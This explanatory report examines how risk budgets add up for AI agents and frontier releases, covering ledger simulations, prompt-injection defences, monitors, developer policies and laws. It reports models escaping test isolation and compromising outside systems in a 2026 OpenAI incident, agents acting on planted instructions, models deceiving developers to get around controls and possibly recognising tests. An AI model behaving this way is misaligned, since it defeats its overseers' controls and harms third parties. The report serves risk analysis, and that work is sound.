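When Mohammadi's ledger charged half the correct amount, the fleet exceeded the tolerance in 32% of runs, and the ledger gave no warning. Charging four times the correct amount was safer but let through only 5% of the proposed spending.

It also failed when the price alert made purchases harder to reverse. The share of its money the company could recover fell from 75% to 25%, and the fleet exceeded the tolerance in 59% of runs while the ledger still showed it within budget. A charge set before such an alert is too low for purchases made after it. The system can raise the charge for later purchases when it detects a shared cause, but it has to do so quickly. With a delay of five time steps, the fleet still exceeded the tolerance in 39% of runs, and a delay of ten was no better than not detecting the cause at all.

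Shared causes also appear outside the simulation. Mohammadi analysed 38,452 recorded runs from two public tests of AI agents. In one test, researchers had planted malicious instructions in material that the agents would read. On average, a single planted instruction led 84% of the agents that came across it to take the same outside action.

The charge can also leave out rare catastrophes. It is the level that the loss stays under 95% of the time, so an action whose only risk is a 1% chance of bankrupting the company has a charge of zero. Mohammadi chose this measure because operators know it and it takes little compute to simulate, and notes that others are available.

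### Subtracting a score for what happened

Pan and colleagues use a measure that does register such an action. Before each step, their system samples 200 possible results of the proposed action, scores each one for risk, and averages roughly the worst 5%, with slightly more weight on the highest scores. An outcome with a 1% chance makes up about a fifth of that group. The system can still miss much rarer outcomes, since 200 samples have only an 18% chance of including a one-in-a-thousand event.

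The agent may go ahead if this tail estimate fits within the remaining budget. If the estimate is too high, the system asks for a different action, and after about three failed attempts it ends the task with a safe reply. After a permitted step, it subtracts the score of the actual result rather than the tail estimate. The remaining budget is

Bₜ = B − Cₜ,

where B is the original budget, 20 units in the tests, and Cₜ is the sum of the scores so far. Sauté RL also checks what an action might cost and subtracts only what it did cost.

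Suppose the budget is 20 units and a step usually scores 1 but scores 8 one time in twenty, so that its tail estimate is 8. An account that subtracted the estimate for each step would allow two steps and have 4 units left. Pan and colleagues' account subtracts the actual score, so an agent that has only ordinary results can take thirteen steps. After twelve it still has 8 units, exactly enough for one more, and then the system stops it.

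This matters if an 8-unit result is a catastrophe, because the agent then has about a 49% chance of causing one within thirteen steps, compared with about 10% within two. If the result is a moderate harm that the budget can absorb, the account works as intended, because the total is still within 20 units.

Luck may affect the account less than this example suggests, because much of the score depends on the type of operation. Under Pan and colleagues' published rules, a high-risk operation starts at 6 units, and the system multiplies this by 2.2 if the operation is irreversible. A deletion therefore scores about 13 units, before any adjustment by the language model that also rates each step. A second deletion wouldn't fit in the budget even if the first did no harm. Luck helps an agent more when the result contains less risky material than it might have, for example no personal data.

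Pan and colleagues tested the system against attacks that plant malicious instructions, either directly in the user's request or indirectly in material the agent reads. Across four language models, direct attacks succeeded 45% of the time with the system, compared with 77% without any defence. For indirect attacks, the rates were 30% with the system and 49% without any defence. The agents did their ordinary tasks about as well as before but needed 2.3 times as much computation.

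The shared budget seems to be an important part of this. When the researchers removed it and kept the rest of the system, direct attacks succeeded about 86% of the time and indirect ones 55%. But they didn't compare it with a budget that subtracts the tail estimate, so the tests don't show how much extra risk the agents took after lucky steps. Nearly half of direct attacks still succeeded with the shared budget in place, so an operator can't treat the 20 units as a limit on the probability of harm.

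### Estimating the current risk instead of keeping a total

*CENTRY* treats risk as a level that can rise and fall, so its budget is a cap on current risk rather than an allowance that gets used up. It updates its risk estimates for the system's data, hardware and models after every interaction. If an estimate exceeds its maximum, *CENTRY* can restrict the component that seems responsible, for instance by blocking an unreliable data source.

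A risky action that ended well last week uses none of today's budget. A long run of normal behaviour can lower the estimated risk, leaving more room under the maximum, while suspicious behaviour raises the estimate and leaves less room.

*CENTRY* aims to ensure that at any moment, given everything observed so far, the chance that any of the three risks exceeds its maximum during the next T steps is at most δ. It does this by dividing δ among the risks and steps. With δ at 5% and ten steps, each of the thirty shares is about 0.17%. Meeting the limit also requires accurate enough estimates and a restriction that works for the operator to use.

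At the next step, the same 5% applies to the following ten steps, with nothing subtracted for the risk already taken. If a system used the full 5% in each of ten successive periods, the chance of exceeding a maximum at least once would be about 40%. Exceeding a maximum means that the level of risk was too high for a time, whether or not harm followed. An operator who wants to cap the chance of ever losing the data would need a separate ledger.

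Re-estimating has an advantage after a near miss. *CENTRY* illustrates this with an assistant that gives clinicians information about medicines. The assistant normally answers cautiously, but this time it says, without citing a source, that two drugs need no special review. The monitor had estimated a 4% chance of such an answer. The monitor puts the probability of a problem with the data at 98%, above the maximum of 30%, and requires the assistant to find two approved sources that agree before it gives another confident answer.

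Nobody in the example knows whether the answer was wrong or whether it hurt a patient. The monitor tightens the restrictions because the behaviour was unusual, so it would have done the same if the result had been harmless. A ledger of realised losses would not have shown the warning in that case. All the numbers in the example are assumptions, and no experiments on real systems support *CENTRY* yet.

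## What do frontier AI developers' risk thresholds assume about past luck?

OpenAI and Anthropic judge what their current models can do and how well the safeguards work, and they use past outcomes as evidence on those two questions. They don't allow a new model less risk because earlier models posed risks, or more because those models did no harm. Neither company states this as a rule, but it follows from their policies, which include no running total of risk.

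Both are frontier developers, companies that build the most capable AI models. Each has published a policy on when a model is too dangerous to release or keep training, as has Google DeepMind. None of the three policies works like the database operator's 1% cap.

### How OpenAI judges a release

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) deals with harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It covers three capabilities: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research itself. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical, at which OpenAI requires stronger safeguards. For example, a model is High in biology if it gives people with only basic training meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

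OpenAI may deploy a model with High capability only once safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A model with Critical capability needs such safeguards during development as well. A group of OpenAI staff therefore assesses the model's capability first, then the risk that remains after safeguards are applied. The group makes a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership decides.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework gives no figure for how much residual risk is acceptable. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary, argues that the framework is a weak commitment because its sections on safeguards contain almost nothing about the level of assurance. Nobody could keep a charge ledger under the framework either, because it sets no initial risk budget to charge against.

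OpenAI assesses every frontier model it plans to release and big changes to how people can use an existing one, such as letting customers retrain it. But a new deployment needs a full assessment only if it might reach a threshold whose risks no existing safeguards report addresses. OpenAI can therefore release a tenth model under the same report as the first nine, and it expects most deployments to need few new safeguards.

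The clearest statement about past luck is in a footnote, where OpenAI writes that past deployments are an important source of information about existing risks, but that new kinds of severe harm may need significant safeguards even if they have never happened. OpenAI therefore can't drop a safeguard against biological weapons just because nobody has yet used its models to make such a weapon.

OpenAI also had a good reason to discount its own safe record. It explained in 2025 that its models had so far been too weak to pose severe risks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, even without safeguards. The record therefore provides little evidence about whether the safeguards will hold once a model is capable of such harm, just as shuttle launches in warm weather provided little evidence about a launch at 36°F.

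OpenAI may reassess a model it has already approved if there is evidence that a safeguard isn't working as expected, or if a better technique for drawing out the model's abilities becomes available. The second reason matters because OpenAI treats any single test as a lower bound on what a model can do. Both reasons concern the estimate of risk and apply whether or not anyone was hurt.

### Anthropic's periodic accounts

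Anthropic comes closer to adding risks together. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose current version took effect in July, the company publishes a risk report every three to six months. Each report covers all the models it has publicly deployed as of a given date, plus any internal models that pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports. The company must estimate the absolute risk remaining from each type of threat, assess the overall risk, and explain whether the benefits justify it.

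This adds up risk across models but not over time. Suppose Anthropic has five models in use, each with an independent 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe in the next six months. A report should put the combined risk at about 0.5%. If the next nine reports give the same figure, each may seem acceptable, but the chance of a catastrophe over the five years is 4.9%. (The figures are invented, because Anthropic sets no numerical limit either.)

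Between reports, Anthropic publishes a separate analysis if it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed publicly. It also publishes one within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks. A series of models, each about as dangerous as the last, would not trigger a separate analysis, though the next regular report would cover those still in use.

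In each report, Anthropic must also discuss its decisions to use such internal models since the last report, and whether those decisions still look reasonable given what it has learned. This is a sensible way to catch errors in the estimates. But if a decision turns out to have been riskier than Anthropic thought, the policy doesn't require the company to take less risk later to compensate.

A running total would matter most for temporary lapses. Anthropic promises to make a strong attempt to keep lasting changes in its safeguards from significantly increasing risk, but explicitly excludes temporary changes. It must report noteworthy temporary changes and their effect on overall risk, but nobody has to add up the risk from all of them. A monitoring system that is down for a week might add very little risk, but twenty such weeks could add a lot.

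### Comparing the risk with what others have released

Both companies sometimes allow themselves to consider marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what other developers' models already pose. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that this has happened, find that relaxing its own safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change. It must also remain more protective than the rival.

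Comparing each new AI model's added risk with the existing risk can hide how much the total grows. If the world already faces a 5% risk from AI models and each release adds 0.1 percentage points, each addition looks small. But after twenty releases the total is 7%, and another 0.1 points looks even smaller by comparison.

OpenAI's framework limits this in two ways. It measures help with biological weapons against the tools available in 2021, so a model doesn't fall below the threshold merely because similar models are now common. And when OpenAI judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the risk from other companies' deployments but not from its own, so it can't use its earlier releases to excuse the next one. Rivals can still use OpenAI's releases to excuse theirs, because the framework binds only OpenAI. Developers couldn't gradually weaken one another's safeguards this way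 if each kept its own stronger than the weakest rival's.

Until February 2026, Anthropic promised to keep the absolute risk from its models acceptable whatever other developers did. It dropped that promise, arguing that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace. It must now acknowledge when it considers the absolute risk significant, even if its own contribution is small. If an argument about its marginal contribution to risk plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the report.

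Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) starts from capability levels at which a model could pose severe risks without additional mitigations. The company's overview, *The Frontier Safety Framework*, describes watching for these levels throughout a model's life and preparing mitigations in advance. The levels are defined by what a model can do, so a record of safe releases cannot bring a model below one. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside commentary, welcomes several of the latest changes but finds that the company still relies on its own judgement, with little external accountability.

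### What the laws add

Governments have begun to turn such policies into legal duties. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to satisfy California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) and the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice.

Before putting one of its most advanced models on the European market, a developer that signs the EU code must decide whether the model's risks are acceptable. It sets its own criteria, usually tiers of capability, and must leave a safety margin for what it might have got wrong. The margin should reflect, among other things, how accurate similar assessments have been, so a developer whose earlier estimates proved too optimistic should leave a wider margin next time. This is a reasonable way for bad luck to affect a limit, because it responds to the error in the estimate. Serious incidents and near misses can also require a fresh assessment.

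SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Ten incidents that each killed ten people would fall outside the definition. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. These include some that hurt nobody, such as a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets a 72-hour deadline, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

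| Policy | What the developer judges | When it judges | What prompts another look |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Capability, then residual risk | Before deployment, and during development for Critical models | Failing safeguards, or better ways to draw out abilities |
| Anthropic | Residual risk of all the models in use | Every three to six months | A significantly more capable or riskier model |
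| Google DeepMind | Whether a model reaches a capability level | Throughout the model's life | A model reaching a level |
| EU code | Whether a model's risk is acceptable, with a margin | Before the model goes on the market | Serious incidents, near misses or material changes |
| SB 53 | Catastrophic risk, by the developer's own thresholds | When it deploys a new frontier model | A yearly review of its framework |

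The EU code and the two state laws don't cap the combined risk of a developer's releases, but they do require developers to report incidents. A regulator would need the resulting shared record to check whether developers' risk estimates are accurate.

### What a hundred releases add up to

If a developer judges each release afresh and accepts a 0.1% risk of catastrophe each time, the risk accumulates as it does with repeated resets. Over a hundred releases, the total is about 9.5% if the risks are independent. If they aren't, it could be anywhere from 0.1%, when the only danger is one flaw that all the releases share, to 10%, when no two releases can both cause a catastrophe.

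The true total is probably somewhere in between, because developers reuse safeguards and train new models much like old ones. If half of each release's risk comes from one flaw that they all share and the other half is independent, the total is about 4.9%. The lower figure isn't entirely reassuring, since a shared flaw would affect every model at once.

Developers can also misjudge the risk of all their releases in the same way. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the true risk per release is 0.01% and a 10% chance that it is 0.91%. The average is still 0.1%, but the total risk over a hundred releases is about 6.9%, and most of it comes from the 10% chance that the developer has badly underestimated the risk.

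In this last case, a safe record lowers the estimated risk, but only modestly. After fifty releases without a catastrophe, the chance that the developer is in the dangerous situation falls from 10% to 6.6%, and the estimated risk of the next release falls by less than a third, from 0.1% to 0.07%.

Annual risk also depends on the pace of releases. A developer that accepts a 0.1% risk per release runs about a 1% risk a year with ten releases and 2% with twenty. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports a related suggestion in Anthropic's October roadmap, that policies against deploying dangerous models may need to be paired with measures on how fast AI research proceeds. A limit on pace would slow the build-up of risk even if nobody tracked the total, but it wouldn't stop it.

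### Reasons to judge each release afresh

The best argument for judging each release afresh is that the risk of a release isn't fixed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, makes a version of this argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He argues that the risk depends on how carefully developers train, test and restrain their models, and rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed probability of disaster. If better safeguards make the hundredth release much safer than the first, it would be odd to block the hundredth because the first was dangerous.

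That is a good reason to revise the estimates, but the risks still add up, and the total depends on how fast they fall. If the first release carries a 0.1% risk and each later one carries 5% less than the one before, the total never exceeds 2%, however many releases follow. If the risk stays at 0.1% per release, the total approaches 100% as releases continue. A developer that relies on Amodei's argument therefore needs a limit that gets stricter with each generation.

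Another problem is that nobody has a reliable unit for adding up risk. A limit on risk addresses what people care about, but estimates of the probability and severity of AI catastrophes are very uncertain. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung therefore recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and then base their decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. But capabilities can't be added up the way probabilities can, since two models just below a capability threshold don't amount to one above it.

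The risk of a release can also change afterwards. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that what a frontier model can do depends on how people prompt it, which tools they connect it to and what other systems it interacts with. They consider current methods for anticipating misuse immature. A 0.1% risk entered in the ledger on the day of release would be too low as soon as somebody found a way to make the model much more useful to an attacker.

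A developer could allow for this by deducting a model's risk from the budget gradually, while the model is in use. If the risk is spread evenly over a year, the developer could deduct a quarter of it every three months, deduct more when new tools make the model more dangerous, and stop if it withdraws the model. The risk for the remaining months would then be available for something else, because it would never be taken. Anthropic's periodic reports would be a natural place to record these deductions, since they already cover every deployed model.

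The case for counting risk cumulatively is that, although each release has new capabilities and safeguards, the public exposed to a catastrophe is largely the same each time. Someone who would accept a 1% risk from AI over the next decade would not be reassured to hear that each of a hundred releases carries a risk below 0.1%, because the total could still exceed 1%. The combined risk allowed by the FAA's separate limits for launch and re-entry can at least be calculated in advance, whereas AI developers don't say how many releases there will be.

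It could still be worth keeping a rough running total of risk across releases. The estimates might be wrong by a factor of ten, but a developer that refuses to add them up for that reason still relies on them to approve each release. Ziosi and colleagues note that conventional risk management sets criteria for acceptable risk before analysing particular hazards. A developer could set such a criterion for a whole period, for example the highest total risk it would accept over five years, and explain in each report how much of that it thinks it has used.

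### Risk that builds up across companies

A single developer's account of its risk would leave out the risks from other developers. Mehta (2026) argues in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* that existing policies address decisions about single models and do little about risks that build up across models, companies and time. Banking regulation had the same gap before the 2008 financial crisis, when regulators focused on the safety of individual banks. Mehta proposes applying the tools that regulators adopted after the crisis to AI, starting with the models that developers use internally.

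One of the tools is a score for how much damage a model could do if it went wrong:

exposure = C × A × R,

where C is the computing power used in training, A is how autonomously the model can act, and R is how widely it reaches. A and R run from 0 to 1, relative to the most autonomous and most widely deployed systems in the industry. A model with 100 units of computing power, an A of 0.8 and an R of 0.1 scores 8. If its developer then connects it to many more systems and R rises to 0.5, the score is 40, even though there has been no new release. Higher scores would bring stricter controls, such as more isolation from networks, more independent audits or a slower pace of deployment.

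A coordinating body would add up the leading companies' scores and watch how quickly the total rises. It would also look for shared weaknesses. If the same trick for getting around safeguards worked on two companies' models within a short period, it would treat that as a warning about the whole industry. A developer that judges only its own releases could easily miss such a pattern.

Mehta's proposal adds up risk across companies much better than it adds up risk over the years. The way it scales the scores could hide some of the build-up it is meant to reveal. R is measured relative to the most widely deployed model, so if every company doubled the reach of its models, every R would stay the same and only the growth in computing power would show up in the total. The proposal also tracks current exposure, so a dangerous model no longer counts once a company withdraws it.

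Under Mehta's proposal, controls would tighten when capabilities advance quickly and relax when progress is slow. They would tighten after a year of rapid progress even if there had been no accidents, so the proposal doesn't reward good luck. Mehta would let controls relax mainly because rules that sometimes loosen may be more likely to survive a change of government than rules that only get stricter.

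Mehta acknowledges that the comparison with banking fails in places. Accountants can check a bank's capital against its balance sheet, but no comparable check exists for an AI model's capabilities. Nor does anyone have a remedy for the spread of a dangerous system equivalent to a central bank's lending in a crisis. Ratios and buffers based on uncertain measurements of capabilities could also give false assurance. Mehta therefore wants to test the scheme in exercises before anyone relies on it.

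### What OpenAI changed after an incident

A real case of bad luck occurred in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI was testing its models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. It had reduced some safeguards so that the tests would show what the models could do. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes how the models got around the controls meant to isolate them. They compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, which nobody had told them to target.

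OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company responded by immediately stopping its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored more limited code execution, then decided case by case which work could safely resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in mid-August.

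Before the incident, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered most dangerous and didn't cover every training run or test in which models used tools. Afterward, it required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as the model Sol. If the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

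OpenAI strengthened its isolation because it had learned that the isolation was weaker than it thought, not as a penalty for having used up a budget. It stopped the affected work in the meantime for the same reason. If the agents had escaped in the same way but found Hugging Face's systems offline, the evidence about OpenAI's controls would have been almost as strong, and the same response would have been justified. It is harder to know whether OpenAI would have done as much after a near miss.

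The incident also wasn't the only cause. In the same weeks, OpenAI found signs that an upcoming model, Astra, might be the first to reach the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company could no longer rule this out. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework requires. The framework would have required this even if no model had ever escaped from a test.

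In 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached a Critical level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that a rewrite was under way. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra had met the threshold, but it still linked to the 2025 framework. OpenAI had changed its practical safeguards within weeks of the incident but was slower to update its written policy.

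Wider monitoring also made OpenAI's record more informative. On 7 August the company began requiring monitoring whenever Astra used tools, not only during training and tests. A month with no detected incidents after that change is better evidence of safety than one before the incident, when some tool use went unmonitored.

### Has a quiet period ever loosened a limit?

In the changes documented in their current policies, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI cites a period without incidents as a reason to loosen a limit. Both companies have relaxed requirements, but they gave other reasons.

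Anthropic's change log is more detailed. In October 2024 the company lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months to as much as six, because the shorter interval had led teams to run frequent tests instead of better ones. It also stopped automatically requiring stronger safeguards at a certain level of autonomous ability, because it had decided that the ability was less dangerous than it first assumed. In May 2025 it stopped requiring one of its security standards to protect against sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that the few employees able to steal a model didn't significantly affect the risks in question. In February 2026 it gave up its unconditional promise on absolute risk in response to competition.

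When OpenAI revised its framework in 2025, it stopped tracking persuasion as a source of severe harm because persuasion didn't fit the new criteria. It also moved nuclear and radiological risks to a category for further research, partly because outsiders can't fully study them without classified information.

These are the reasons the companies chose to publish. A safe record may also have made their staff more comfortable with a looser rule without anyone writing that down, as seems to have happened with the US Air Force's launch limit. Several uneventful years could easily influence a judgement like Anthropic's that a level of autonomy was less dangerous than it had assumed.

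Anthropic openly uses its past experience as evidence that the risk is low. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that its current models are unlikely to have undetected severe, pervasive misalignment, meaning harmful aims that affect their behaviour across many situations. The argument rests partly on experience with earlier models. The report acknowledges that a model's dangerous abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as it gets larger, and that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. Either would weaken the argument from experience. If models behave well because they know they are being tested, a long record of good behaviour is much weaker evidence of how they would behave otherwise.

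Developers have also tightened limits without waiting for a bad outcome. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models, saying that safety and security measures had to keep up with the pace of development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).
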